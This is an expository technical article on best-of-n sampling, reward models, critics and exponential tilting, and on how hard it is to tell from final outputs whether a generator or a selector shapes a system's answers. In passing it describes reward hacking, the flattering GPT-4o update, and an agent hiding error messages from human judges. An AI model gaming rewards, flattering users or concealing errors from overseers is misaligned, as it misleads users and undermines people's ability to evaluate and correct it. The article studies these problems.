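# Separating generator and verifier objectives in best-of-n and critic-based AI systems

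## What are generators, selectors and critics, and what would it mean for an output to reveal their objectives?

Many AI systems answer a question in two steps. First, a language model (the kind of program behind ChatGPT) acts as the *generator* and proposes one or more answers. Then either a *selector* scores the answers and picks one, or a *critic* writes comments on an answer's flaws so that a model can rewrite it. Users normally see only the final answer.

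This design makes it hard to tell which part of the system causes a pattern in its answers. Suppose a chat system gives long answers. The generator may write mostly long answers, or it may write short and long ones about equally often and the selector may keep the long ones. The final answers could look the same in both cases, but a developer who wanted shorter ones would have to change the generator in the first case and the selector in the second.

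Selection works because a language model's responses are random. Given a prompt, the model assigns a probability to each possible response, and the software draws one according to those probabilities, so asking the same question four times can produce four different answers.

### Three ways to combine the parts

PRISM, a collection of people's judgments on answers from many language models, includes the question of who the South African president is. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) reproduces two of the answers. One model gave only a name, Jacob Zuma, who left office in 2018. GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions change and that the user should check recent sources. The human judge preferred GPT-4's answer.

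Suppose a chat system handles this question by *best-of-n* sampling. The generator draws n answers independently, a reward model gives each prompt and response pair a number that is higher for better responses, and the system returns the answer with the highest score. With n = 4, the generator might produce "Jacob Zuma", "Cyril Ramaphosa", Ramaphosa's name with a caveat about checking sources, and a long paragraph on the history of the office ending with his name. These four answers are the *candidate set*. If the answer with the caveat scores highest, the user sees only that one. The probabilities of the system's final answers form the *system distribution*, which generally differs from the generator's distribution. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, note that n = 1 reproduces the generator's distribution, while a larger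 n raises the reward and moves the outputs further from that distribution.

In the second arrangement the selector is a *verifier*, which checks whether an answer is correct. For a mathematics problem it might compare the final number with a known solution; for code it might run tests. Here it would look up the president and pass every answer that names Ramaphosa. Three of the four candidates pass with equal scores, so the verifier doesn't determine which of those three the user gets. The generator determines their length and tone, and a tie-breaking rule chooses among them. A verifier can still change the length of answers indirectly if the generator's longer answers are correct more often.

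The terms "reward model" and "verifier" overlap, since a reward model may capture human preferences or measure correctness (*Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N*, 2026). Other selectors fit neither term well. *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N* (2026) describes majority voting, which returns the most common answer, and a method that shows a reasoning model all the candidates at once and asks for the number of the best one. It reports that small trained selectors also improved the choice among answers from stronger generators, so developers can build a selector separately and move it from one generator to another. The selector's quality also matters separately from the generator's. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) observes that drawing more samples makes a correct answer more likely to be available but doesn't ensure that the system selects it.

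The third arrangement is a loop of draft, critique and revision. The generator drafts "Jacob Zuma". The critic writes that Zuma has left office and that the answer should name the current president. A *reviser', often the same model as the generator, reads the critique and writes a new answer. Under best-of-n, the generator writes every final answer in full, but a revised answer may take some of its content from the critic and be one that the generator would almost never have produced without the critique.

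Deployed systems mix these designs. *Accelerating Mathematical and Scientific Discovery with Gemini Deep Think* (Luong and Mirrokni, 2026) describes Aletheia, a Google DeepMind mathematics system in which a verifier can pass a solution, send it to a reviser for minor fixes, or send the problem back to the generator for a fresh start. Liu (2026), in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, likens a similar loop to a mathematician and a referee. The comparison fits less well when the referee also writes. In Microsoft's Researcher, one model drafts a report, and a second reviews it and then generates an enhanced version. The design is meant to improve the report "without turning the reviewer into a second author" (gauravanand, 2026, *Introducing multi-model intelligence in Researcher*).

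### How the parts acquire their tendencies

Developers usually train a reward model on comparisons, because people find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to write an ideal one. Annotators see a prompt with two responses and mark the one they prefer. The developers then take a pretrained language model, remove its final output layer, and put in its place a component that outputs a single number. To connect that number to the annotators' choices they use the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a person prefers response A to response B depends only on the difference between their rewards:

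$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma\big(r(A) - r(B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The probability that an annotator chooses A is one half if A and B have equal rewards, and about 88% if A's reward is 2 higher. Training adjusts the model's parameters to make the annotators' recorded choices as probable as possible.

Adding 5 to every reward would leave all these probabilities unchanged, so a score of 7 has no meaning by itself. As Liu and colleagues put it, only reward differences are *identifiable* from comparisons, which means that even unlimited data of this kind would determine only the differences.

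A deeper limit is that a single preference label does not show why the judge preferred an answer. GPT-4's answer about South Africa was right, but it was also longer and more cautious than its rival, and any of these qualities could have decided the judgment. If correct answers in the data tend to be long, a reward model can fit many of the labels by scoring length. Annotators also make mistakes because they work under time pressure, and they may reward a wrong answer for sounding confident, according to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026). The trained score is therefore a *proxy reward*, a stand-in for the developers' intended standard, which researchers often call the *gold reward*.

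*Reward-model exploitation*, or reward hacking, occurs when errors in the proxy give high scores to outputs that are not good. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) treats it as an instance of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to fail once people optimise for it. A reward model that overrates caveats might give its top score to an answer that names Zuma and then advises the user to check recent sources.

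The generator has a longer training history. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a vast body of text. Developers then fine-tune it on examples of good responses, and usually train it further with reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how developers rate the model's responses with a set of reward signals in this last stage and update the model to make highly rated responses more likely. A generator may thus be shaped by one reward model before another selects among its answers.

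Each stage of training can leave tendencies in a model. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, and that later training draws out and refines one of them, the Assistant. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), researchers put four variants of a model through identical later training, and the variants whose pretraining text portrayed AI favourably remained better aligned than the baselines. If a generator flatters, it could have learned to do so at any of these stages.

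Developers often limit how far reinforcement learning moves a model by penalising its *KL divergence* from the earlier version. The same quantity measures how far a selector moves a system from its generator. It is the average, over the system's outputs, of the logarithm of each output's probability under the system divided by its probability under the generator:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{system} \,\|\, \text{generator}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \text{system}}\left[\log \frac{p_{\text{system}}(y)}{p_{\text{generator}}(y)}\right].$$

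The divergence is zero when the two distributions agree. If the only possible answers were "Zuma" and "Ramaphosa", and selection raised Ramaphosa's share from 50% to 75%, it would be about 0.13 with natural logarithms. Beirami and colleagues take a small value as a sign that the system largely keeps the generator's capabilities. The divergence measures how much the distribution changed but doesn't show which answers became more or less likely.

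### What "objective" can mean

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes several meanings of a system's "objective". The *training objective* is the criterion the training process used to shape the system. The *behavioural objective* is the one the system's behaviour appears to optimise. An *internal objective* is one the system represents and uses to choose its outputs.

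Their example is an agent trained with a reward for reaching doors in a maze where every door happens to be red. Its behaviour during training is equally consistent with seeking doors and with seeking red things, and only a maze with blue doors and other red objects would separate the two. Similarly, if a reward model's training data contain mostly long correct answers, its scores on those data could reflect either correctness or length.

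Outputs bear most directly on the behavioural sense of "objective", and the word has that sense from here on unless qualified. This sense applies very broadly. Hubinger and colleagues concede that even a bottle cap has a behavioural objective, which is to behave like a bottle cap. Attributing an objective to a part is informative only when the description is much simpler than a list of what the part did and predicts what the part will do on new prompts.

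Talking about an objective is fairly natural for a selector, since a reward model computes a score and the open question is which features of an answer raise it. A generator need not score anything. Its "objective" here means its stable tendency to make some kinds of answer more probable across many prompts, such as long, agreeable or cautious ones, and doesn't imply a goal. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, show how a tendency can look like a goal. They had a language model navigate a grid that contained a useless key. It picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its suboptimal moves went towards the key, although it almost always reached its assigned destination. This tendency can be measured without settling whether the model in any sense wanted the key.

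One could instead look inside the model. Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026), in *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, did this for a model that writes code and found 122 attention heads (components that move information between positions in a text) whose outputs encode the next sub-task. From these outputs, they could usually describe the sub-task before the model began to write it. When they transplanted the encoding into a program in another language, the model usually carried out the same operation there. This is good evidence of an internal state that guides action. But the prompts had spelled out the sub-tasks, and cutting those heads off from the task description left performance largely intact, so the model had other ways to produce the same behaviour. These results also fall far short of showing that one could find a preference for flattery.

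Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that anyone can measure goal-directedness objectively, whether by behaviour or by internal probes. One of their reasons is that an observer may be unable to tell how fine-grained a goal is, such as whether an agent aims to win a match or to win it by a certain margin. The same problem arises with selectors, because "favours long answers", "favours thorough answers" and "favours answers with caveats" may all fit the same choices. It is less damaging there, because a reward model's scores don't depend on how we describe them, and we can test the descriptions against each other by scoring new answers that are long but not thorough. Arghal and colleagues stress that capability is a further complication. A generator that never gives a short correct answer may be unable to write one.

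### Why attribution matters, and what an investigator can see

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users and validated their doubts and anger, and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI tentatively blamed a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which may have weakened the main signal that had limited flattery. These signals acted through training and did not pick among finished answers, but an engineer repairing a best-of-n system would also have to work out which component caused the fault. If the selector causes padding by favoring long answers, it will still pick the longest candidate after the generator is trained to write more briefly. Replacing the selector won't help if every candidate is padded.

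How well anyone can answer such a question depends on what they can observe. Many outsiders can see only the final outputs. Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, for instance, generates several chains of reasoning in parallel and revises or combines them into one answer, and Google has disclosed little about how it built the system, according to the article *Agent Solves Stubborn Math Problems*. An outsider can count how often the system's answers contain a caveat, but not how often the discarded reasoning did.

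An investigator with *final outputs plus samples from the generator alone* can compare the two. If a quarter of the generator's answers about South Africa include a caveat, but nine tenths of the full system's answers do, then selection has favoured answers with caveats. The selector may still have been scoring something else that tends to occur with caveats, such as naming the right president.

Developers can usually keep *full candidate sets with scores*, which include the rejected answers as well as the winner. (The equivalent for a critique loop is a record of the drafts, comments and revisions.) An investigator can then compare the winner with a near miss that differs mainly in length, and can find the prompts on which every candidate was padded, so the selector had no unpadded answer to choose. However, the scores cover only answers that the generator produced. If it never wrote a short,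 correct answer with a caveat, the investigator cannot tell from the record how the selector would have scored one.

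## What does picking the best of n answers do to the outputs?

Best-of-n sampling is simple enough that an exact formula gives its system distribution from the generator's probabilities, the selector's ranking of the answers, and n. Working through a case where all three are known makes it easier to see what an investigator could infer when one is missing.

### Deriving the distribution

For a given prompt and an answer y, let F(y) be the probability that one draw from the generator scores no higher than y, and let F⁻(y) be the probability that it scores strictly lower. If no two answers share a score, F(y) − F⁻(y) is the generator's probability of y.

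The system returns y when y is the highest-scoring of n independent draws. All n draws score no higher than y with probability F(y)ⁿ. In some of those cases every draw scores strictly lower than y, so y isn't in the candidate set at all, and this happens with probability F⁻(y)ⁿ. Subtracting leaves the cases in which y is the best candidate:

$$p_{\text{system}}(y) = F(y)^n - F^-(y)^n.$$

Beirami and colleagues derive the same formula geometrically. They arrange the answers along a line of length 1, from the lowest score on the left to the highest on the right, and give each answer a segment as long as its generator probability. Drawing an answer is then the same as picking a random point on the line, and best-of-n returns the answer whose segment contains the rightmost of n such points.

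Suppose the generator produces answers A, B and C with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the selector ranks C above B above A. Then F is 0.5 for A, 0.8 for B and 1 for C. With n = 4, the system's probabilities are:

- A: 0.5⁴ = 0.0625
- B: 0.8⁴ − 0.5⁴ = 0.3471
- C: 1 − 0.8⁴ = 0.5904

The generator's most common answer has become the system's rarest, and the rarest has become the most common.

If several answers tie, the formula gives their combined probability. A system that breaks ties at random then keeps them in the generator's proportions. If a verifier fails A and passes both B and C, then with n = 4 the system returns A only when all four draws are A, which happens 6.25% of the time. The remaining 93.75% splits three to two between B and C, a ratio that comes entirely from the generator.

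Long answers call for a different version of the formula. Any particular 500-word text has a minuscule probability, so F and F⁻ are almost equal and the scores form a nearly continuous range. In that case

$$\frac{p_{\text{system}}(y)}{p_{\text{generator}}(y)} = n\,F(y)^{n-1}.$$

Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024) use this version in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* and consider the approximation mild because a language model could write so many different responses. With n = 4, the top-scoring answers become four times as common and answers at the median become half as common. Answers become more common only if they score above about the 63rd percentile of the generator's answers.

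### What selection can and cannot change

The formula uses only the order of the scores, so any change that preserves the ranking leaves the output distribution unchanged, as *BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024) points out. Scores of 1, 2 and 3 for A, B and C give the same distribution as scores of 1, 2 and 1,000. Even unlimited outputs from a best-of-4 system would not show whether the selector scored C slightly or far above B.

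Whether best-of-n makes an answer more or less common depends on how the answer ranks among those the generator tends to write. If we keep the selector but reverse the generator's probabilities, so that A, B and C have probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, best-of-4 cuts B from 30% to about 6%. With the original generator, it raised B to about 35%. Someone who tracked only B would conclude that the selector disfavoured it in one system and favoured it in the other. Changing the number of draws can also reverse the effect. With the original generator, B's share is 39% at n = 2 but only 16% at n = 8, because C appears among the candidates more often as n grows.

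Selection can make an answer at most n times as likely as it is in a single draw from the generator, because the system can return an answer only if the generator proposes it at least once in n draws. If the generator writes an answer 1% of the time, that answer can make up at most 4% of the outputs at n = 4, however high its score. An answer with zero probability never appears. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) treats this as a matter of *coverage*, meaning whether the generator gives enough probability to the answers that score well. An answer may therefore be missing from the outputs because of poor coverage rather than a low score.

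Picking the best of n answers limits how much more common an answer can become, but not how much rarer. With n = 16, an answer can become at most 16 times as common, but one with the median score becomes about 2,000 times rarer. Sessa and colleagues describe this as a penalty on bad answers that grows exponentially with n.

### How far the outputs move

For the KL divergence between the system and the generator, researchers commonly use the formula

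$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{system} \,\|\, \text{generator}) = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

With natural logarithms this is about 0.64 for n = 4, 1.8 for n = 16 and 5.9 for n = 1,000. Beirami and colleagues proved that in general it is only an upper bound, though many papers had treated it as exact. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) shows that for it to be exact, each answer must have its own score, and the scores must have a continuous distribution with no gaps. The upper bound still holds when answers share scores, provided that selection doesn't change the mix of answers at each score. Random tie-breaking meets that condition.

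In the A, B, C example the true divergence is 0.56, below the formula's 0.64, because candidates can repeat and a second copy of B gives the selector no extra choice. As n grows, the system gets closer to always answering C, and its divergence levels off at log 5, or about 1.6, while the formula keeps rising. Beirami and colleagues show that the error is at most 2n(n − 1) times the probability of the generator's most likely answer. For an essay prompt, this bound is negligible at small n. For a question such as "What is the capital of France?", where Google's Gemma 9B model concentrates its probability on very few answers, they found the formula loose even at n of about 20.

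When the formula is exact, the divergence depends only on n. For the same n, a selector that prefers long answers would move the outputs as far as one that prefers short answers. Someone who measured the divergence could estimate how many candidates the system draws, but could not tell what it selects for.

The same is true of a system's *win rate*, the share of comparisons in which the selector scores the system's answer above a fresh answer from the generator. Gui and colleagues show that, with continuous scores, the win rate is always n/(n + 1), because the system had n of the n + 1 draws and each draw was equally likely to score highest. At n = 4 the win rate is 80%, even if the selector's scores are unrelated to quality.

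### Exponential tilting and soft best-of-n

In best-of-n, a score of 1,000 has no more effect than a score of 3 if both come top. *Exponential tilting* makes the size of the difference count. It multiplies each answer's generator probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its score r(y), then rescales the results so that they sum to 1:

$$p_{\text{tilted}}(y) = \frac{p_{\text{generator}}(y)\, e^{\beta r(y)}}{Z}.$$

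Here Z is the rescaling constant, and β sets how strongly the scores affect the output probabilities. At β = 0 the generator's probabilities are unchanged, and at very large β nearly all the probability is on the top-scoring answer.

The tilted distribution is the exact solution to a standard training problem, reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, in which developers try to maximise the average score minus 1/β times the divergence. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino, 2026) reviews this result. A model trained on this objective should therefore come close to the tilted distribution if the training works well.

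Under tilting, a one-point advantage in score multiplies the odds of one answer against another by e^β, whatever else the generator might write. Under best-of-n, the factor also depends on the generator. In the example above, best-of-4 multiplied the odds of B against A by about 9 with the original generator and by about 25 with the reversed one, though the selector was the same. It is therefore easier to recover a selector's scores from the outputs under tilting than under best-of-n.

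Developers can't usually sample from the tilted distribution directly, because choosing even one token correctly would require a sum over every possible continuation of the text (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, 2025). *Soft best-of-n* is a practical compromise that draws n candidates as usual, then picks one at random with probability proportional to e^(βr). *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) introduces the method and derives its limiting behavior. With n fixed, a very large β gives ordinary best-of-n, and β = 0 gives the generator's original distribution. With β fixed, the method approaches exponential tilting as n grows.

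The table shows each method applied to the original generator with β = 1, first with scores of 0, 1 and 2 for A, B and C, and then with C's score increased to 4.

| Method | Scores of A, B, C | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generator alone | any | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| Best-of-4 | 0, 1, 2 | 6% | 35% | 59% |
| Best-of-4 | 0, 1, 4 | 6% | 35% | 59% |
| Tilting | 0, 1, 2 | 18% | 29% | 53% |
| Tilting | 0, 1, 4 | 4% | 7% | 89% |
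| Soft best-of-4 | 0, 1, 2 | 26% | 34% | 40% |
| Soft best-of-4 | 0, 1, 4 | 20% | 25% | 55% |

Raising C's score has a large effect on tilting but none on best-of-4. It also affects soft best-of-4, but that method can return C at most 59% of the time, because in the other 41% of cases none of the four candidates is C.

*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* proves that the divergence between the tilted distribution and soft best-of-n shrinks in proportion to 1/n. For scores between 0 and 1, it is at most sinh²(β/2)/n. With β = 1 and n = 4, this bound is about 0.07, so the two distributions are already close. With β = 10, the bound stays above 1 until n reaches about 5,500, because strong tilting concentrates the distribution on the best answers, which a small candidate set often lacks.

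### How close best-of-n comes to tilting

For continuous scores there is an exact condition. Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026), in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory*, prove that best-of-n and tilting coincide if and only if the generator's scores follow a shifted exponential distribution,

$$F(y) = e^{\beta (r(y)-b)/(n-1)},$$

where b is the highest possible score. One direction is easy to check. Putting this F into the ratio nF^(n−1) gives n·e^(β(r−b)), which is an exponential tilt.

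Such scores cluster near the top and become sparser below it. Equivalently, each score is the logarithm of the answer's percentile, up to a change of scale and an added constant. Sessa and colleagues derive the same reward by starting from best-of-n, which is equivalent to tilting with the log-percentile as the reward and β = n − 1, with a small correction if the set of answers is finite. Dropping from the 100th percentile to the 50th lowers this reward by as much as dropping from the 50th to the 25th, so the same gap in percentile changes the reward much more among bad answers than among good ones. There is no particular reason to expect a trained reward model's scores to be distributed this way.

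Other theoretical work finds that best-of-n and tilting agree for very long answers without requiring that distribution. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (Yang, Salamatian and colleagues, 2024) assumes that the generator draws every token independently and that an answer's score is the sum of its tokens' scores. It proves that the divergence between best-of-n and tilting, divided by the number of tokens, then goes to zero as answers lengthen. Balasundaram and Rameshwar extend the result to generators in which each token depends on a limited stretch of earlier text.

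These results have limited relevance to deployed systems. The divergence per token can approach zero even when the total divergence is large, and n has to grow exponentially with answer length. At a modest allowance of 0.1 per token, a 100-token answer would need about 22,000 candidates. Reward models also judge whole answers, so their scores aren't necessarily sums of local contributions.

At realistic values of n, the evidence that best-of-n is close to the tilted distribution depends heavily on how many answers are plausible. Mroueh's bound on the divergence between them falls as 1/√n, but it includes a multiplier that grows as the tilting gets stronger. In numerical trials with randomly chosen distributions over more than 1,000 possible outputs, Yang and colleagues found a divergence below 0.01 for every n up to 1,000. With fewer than ten outputs, they could say only that it stayed below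 0.5, which is nearly as large as the whole shift from the generator to best-of-4 in the A, B, C example. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* gives a case with three answers in which best-of-n stays far from the tilted distribution until n is about 50. The generator gives the highest-scoring answer a probability of 5%, so by that point best-of-n returns it about 92% of the time.

Khalaf and colleagues get closer to a tilted distribution by making the number of candidates random. Their *Best-of-Poisson* method draws one candidate plus a Poisson-distributed number of others, and returns the best. If scores are uniformly distributed, its divergence from the generator is less than 0.007 above that of a tilted distribution with the same average score. A developer can make any scores uniform by replacing them with percentiles, but the method then approximates tilting by percentile, which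 ignores how far apart the original scores were.

Two methods with similar win rates can still produce different outputs. Gui and colleagues show that, when scores are continuous, best-of-n achieves almost the highest win rate possible for its KL divergence, and that tilting by percentile achieves the highest. Beirami and colleagues consider three answers with generator probabilities of 30%, 60% and 10%, listed from worst to best. Best-of-2 changes these to 9%, 72% and 19%, while tilting by percentile with the same divergence gives about 11.6%, 64.5% and 23.9%. The win rates are 62.6% for best-of-2 and 63.2% for tilting, so a benchmark could easily miss the difference, even though tilting produces the best answer about a quarter more often.

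Conversely, different selection rules can produce identical outputs. Tilting the original A, B, C generator with β = 1 and scores of 0, 2.23 and 3.16 reproduces the best-of-4 probabilities exactly. An investigator who assumed tilting would take those numbers to be the selector's scores, but a best-of-4 selector could have used any scores that ranked C above B and B above A.

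## Can the final outputs alone show which part is responsible?

The final outputs alone can't show which part is responsible unless the investigator also assumes something about the generator or the selector, because a different generator can always offset the effect of a different selector. If the investigator knows how many answers the system draws, the outputs limit what the generator could be, but they remain consistent with every possible ranking by the selector.

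### Any generator fits with some selector

Suppose an investigator sees only that a system answers A 6.25% of the time, B 34.71% and C 59.04%. These are the best-of-4 outputs from the earlier example, but the investigator doesn't know how the system produced them. Any such distribution equals a generator's distribution multiplied by a weight for each answer:

$$p_{\text{system}}(y) = p_{\text{generator}}(y)\, w(y), \qquad w(y) = \frac{p_{\text{system}}(y)}{p_{\text{generator}}(y)}.$$

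The investigator can therefore pick any generator that gives some probability to every answer, and find the weights by division. If the system uses exponential tilting with β = 1, the selector's scores are the logarithms of these weights, up to an added constant. Three very different accounts then fit the data perfectly:

- The generator produces A, B and C equally often, and the selector scores them 0, 1.71 and 2.25, so it prefers C.
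- The generator already produces them in the observed proportions, and the selector gives them equal scores.
- The generator produces C 87.7% of the time, B 10.7% and A 1.6%, and the selector scores A, B and C at 0, −0.19 and −1.76, so it prefers A.

*Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026) shows more generally that, for any two distributions that cover the same answers, the log-ratio is a reward for which KL-penalised training from one would ideally produce the other. It also notes that this identity does not imply that the training maximised any fixed verifier's score. An investigator can always write down a reward that explains the outputs, so finding one is not evidence that any part of the system computes it.

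### Best-of-n with a known number of draws

Tilting allows the weights to take any values, whereas best-of-n caps them at n. Knowing that the system is best-of-4, for example, might therefore seem to help an investigator tell which part is responsible.

The formula that Beirami and colleagues derived goes from the generator to the outputs, but it also works in reverse. Assume some ranking of the answers, and let G(y) be the share of outputs that rank no higher than y. The winner ranks no higher than y only if all n draws do, so G(y) = F(y)ⁿ and

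$$F(y) = G(y)^{1/n}.$$

The generator's probability of each answer is the increase in F from the answer ranked just below it. G never falls as we move up the ranking and ends at 1, so its n-th root, F, does the same. The probabilities are therefore never negative and sum to 1, which means every assumed ranking yields a valid generator.

For example, suppose the selector ranks A highest and C lowest. From worst to best, the cumulative output shares are 0.5904, 0.9375 and 1, and their fourth roots are 0.877, 0.984 and 1. The differences between successive roots show that the generator must produce C 87.7% of the time, B 10.7% and A 1.6%. These rates reproduce the output shares. The system returns C only when all four draws are C, which happens with probability 0.877⁴, or 59%. It returns A whenever at least one draw is A, which happens 6.25% of the time.

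The other rankings work equally well. Each row below reproduces the observed outputs exactly.

| Assumed ranking, worst to best | Generator's share of A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 50.0% | 30.0% | 20.0% |
| A, C, B | 50.0% | 10.1% | 39.9% |
| B, A, C | 3.2% | 76.8% | 20.0% |
| B, C, A | 1.6% | 76.8% | 21.6% |
| C, A, B | 2.2% | 10.1% | 87.7% |
| C, B, A | 1.6% | 10.7% | 87.7% |

Allowing ties adds further possibilities, including a selector that scores all three answers the same.

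Outputs for more prompts don't help by themselves, because a generator can have different tendencies on each prompt. The investigator could assume that the selector always ranks the shortest answer highest, or that it always ranks the longest highest. Under either assumption, they could construct a generator for each prompt that, with that selector, would account for the outputs.

The outputs do limit what the generator can be like. Suppose a share p of the outputs has some feature, such as being long, and a share q of the generator's answers has it. The system can return a long answer only if at least one draw is long, and must return one if all of them are. Whatever the selector does, this gives

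$$1-(1-p)^{1/n} \;\le\; q \;\le\; p^{1/n}.$$

If 90% of a best-of-4 system's final answers are long, the share of long answers among everything the generator writes could be anywhere from 44% to 97%. It is 44% if the selector picks a long answer whenever it can, and 97% if the selector picks a short one whenever it can. In the second case, the final answers are long only because the generator almost never writes a short one. Replacing the selector would improve matters in the first case and probably make them worse in the second.

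These limits widen as n grows, and an investigator who doesn't know n cannot calculate them. If C ranks highest in the A, B, C example, C makes up 36% of the generator's outputs when n = 2, 20% when n = 4 and about 5% when n = 16.

Economists who study auctions face a similar problem, but they have the advantage of knowing the ranking, because bids are amounts of money. A top bid is the highest of n draws, so they can use the same root to infer the distribution of all bids from the top bids. *Identification of Auction Models Using Order Statistics* (2022) shows that they can sometimes do this even without knowing the number of bidders, if they observe two of the ranked bids from each auction. A chat system's final answer comes without a visible score or a runner-up.

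### Related results on inferring preferences from behaviour

*Inverse reinforcement learning* tries to infer a reward from the behaviour of an agent that pursues it. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) explains the classic limit on what it can recover. Suppose an agent moves through a series of states and tends to take actions with higher long-run reward. If we add a bonus to the reward in each state and subtract from each action's reward the discounted bonus expected in the next state, the agent behaves the same way. The current state's bonus is the same for every action, and the next state's bonus offsets the deduction. This is called *potential-based shaping*. Under the standard model of such an agent, two rewards produce the same behaviour if and only if they differ by shaping.

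A system that answers a prompt once has no next state, so shaping only adds the same constant to every answer's score. Ortega (2026), in *Notes on the Reward Representation of Posterior Updates*, reaches the same result for a process that reweights a known starting distribution. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that behaviour also doesn't determine the reward for actions the agent never takes.

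These limits are much milder than the one in the A, B, C example, because the theorems assume that we already know what the agent would do without a reward. The standard model assumes it would choose uniformly at random. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching*, allow for other starting behaviour, but their method must subtract its influence to recover the agent's values. They suggest using a simple distribution, such as a uniform or Gaussian one. That may be reasonable for a robot's movements, but a uniform distribution over strings of tokens would produce almost nothing but gibberish. An investigator who assumed such a generator would therefore attribute the system's grammar to the selector.

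Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, studies a closer parallel, the pairwise choices that people make when they label data for reward models. In Xing's model, the log-odds that a person chooses one answer over another equal a default tendency plus the difference in reward multiplied by the person's attention. If people choose B over A 70% of the time, the log-odds are about 0.85. The reward gap could be 0.85 with an attention level of 1, or 8.5 with an attention level of 0.1. There could also be no gap at all, with a default of 0.85 in favour of B. Xing proves that any set of rewards can fit any set of choice probabilities if the defaults are free to vary. Exponential tilting has the same structure:

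$$\log \frac{p_{\text{system}}(B)}{p_{\text{system}}(A)} = \log \frac{p_{\text{generator}}(B)}{p_{\text{generator}}(A)} + \beta\,\big(r(B)-r(A)\big).$$

The generator's log-odds take the place of the default, and β takes the place of attention. The outputs determine only the total.

Knowing how the choices came about isn't always enough either. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) considers people who judge an AI agent's work after seeing only part of it, such as an installation log from which the agent has hidden the error messages. Even a researcher who knew exactly what these people believed about the hidden part could not always tell how much they valued each outcome. Their judgments sometimes determine these values up to a constant, but in other cases more ambiguity remains, however many judgments the researcher collects.

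Economists have also studied choices made from options the researcher can't see. Someone who sees only a system's final answers is in a similar position. Barseghyan, Coughlin and colleagues (2019), in *Heterogeneous Choice Sets and Preferences*, point out that if a person had only one option, you can't learn anything about their preferences from the choice. In the best-of-4 account where C ranks lowest, the system returns C only when all four candidates are C, so every C in the outputs was the only option.

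Barseghyan and colleagues show that even a weak assumption about the hidden sets can help. If a person chose from at least two of three options, the chosen one can't be their least favourite. Many such choices let a researcher narrow down the possible preferences without settling on a single answer, which economists call *partial identification*. Barseghyan and colleagues applied this method to people's choices of car insurance deductible, from which some earlier studies had inferred implausibly strong risk aversion. They found that low risk aversion could explain the data, provided that more than three quarters of households had considered only some of the available deductibles. Assuming that people considered every option can therefore lead a researcher to infer strange preferences. An investigator who assumes that the selector had a short answer to choose from could make the same mistake.

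### Do simplicity or prior beliefs settle it?

Some of these explanations may seem far-fetched. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) examines whether preferring the simplest explanation would identify the right one in the case of human preferences. The paper describes a person by a reward and a *planner*, which turns the reward into behaviour and includes all the person's biases. Any reward fits any behaviour if the planner is free to vary. The paper measures the simplicity of a reward and planner together by the length of the shortest computer program that describes them.

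This didn't single out a sensible explanation. The simplest pairs include one with a planner that ignores the reward, and one with a perfectly rational planner and a reward for doing whatever the person did. For every pair that fits the person's behavior, another fits in which the person wants the exact opposite and always fails to get it, and that pair is about equally simple. The further claim that explanations people would find reasonable are more complex than these is a conjecture backed by informal arguments.

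Their argument about opposites also applies to best-of-n. Starting from the true generator and selector, a short program can calculate the outputs, reverse the ranking and take the n-th roots, so the description of the reversed explanation is only slightly longer than that of the true one. A selector that scores everything the same, paired with a generator that matches the outputs, is also simple to describe. This measure of simplicity ignores running time, and calculating the reversed generator exactly would be extremely slow for long answers. But the alternatives can be ordinary, such as a language model that writes long answers 97% of the time.

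Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that human preferences can't be inferred from observation without further assumptions. The problem is easier for AI systems, because the missing information is often a fact that someone could check, such as how often the generator writes C.

An investigator could instead start with a prior, a probability assigned to each explanation before seeing the data. Suppose they consider only the first and last rows of the table and give the first odds of nine to one. Both rows predict the same outputs, so the odds are still nine to one after a million answers. *Semi-parametric Bayesian Partially Identified Models based on Support Function* (2012) makes the general point that in partially identified models, the data can show which values are possible but provide no information about which of those is true. *Nonparametric Bayesian Inference for Partially Identified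 Discrete Response Models* (2026) therefore estimates the choice probabilities, then reports the whole set of explanations that fit them.

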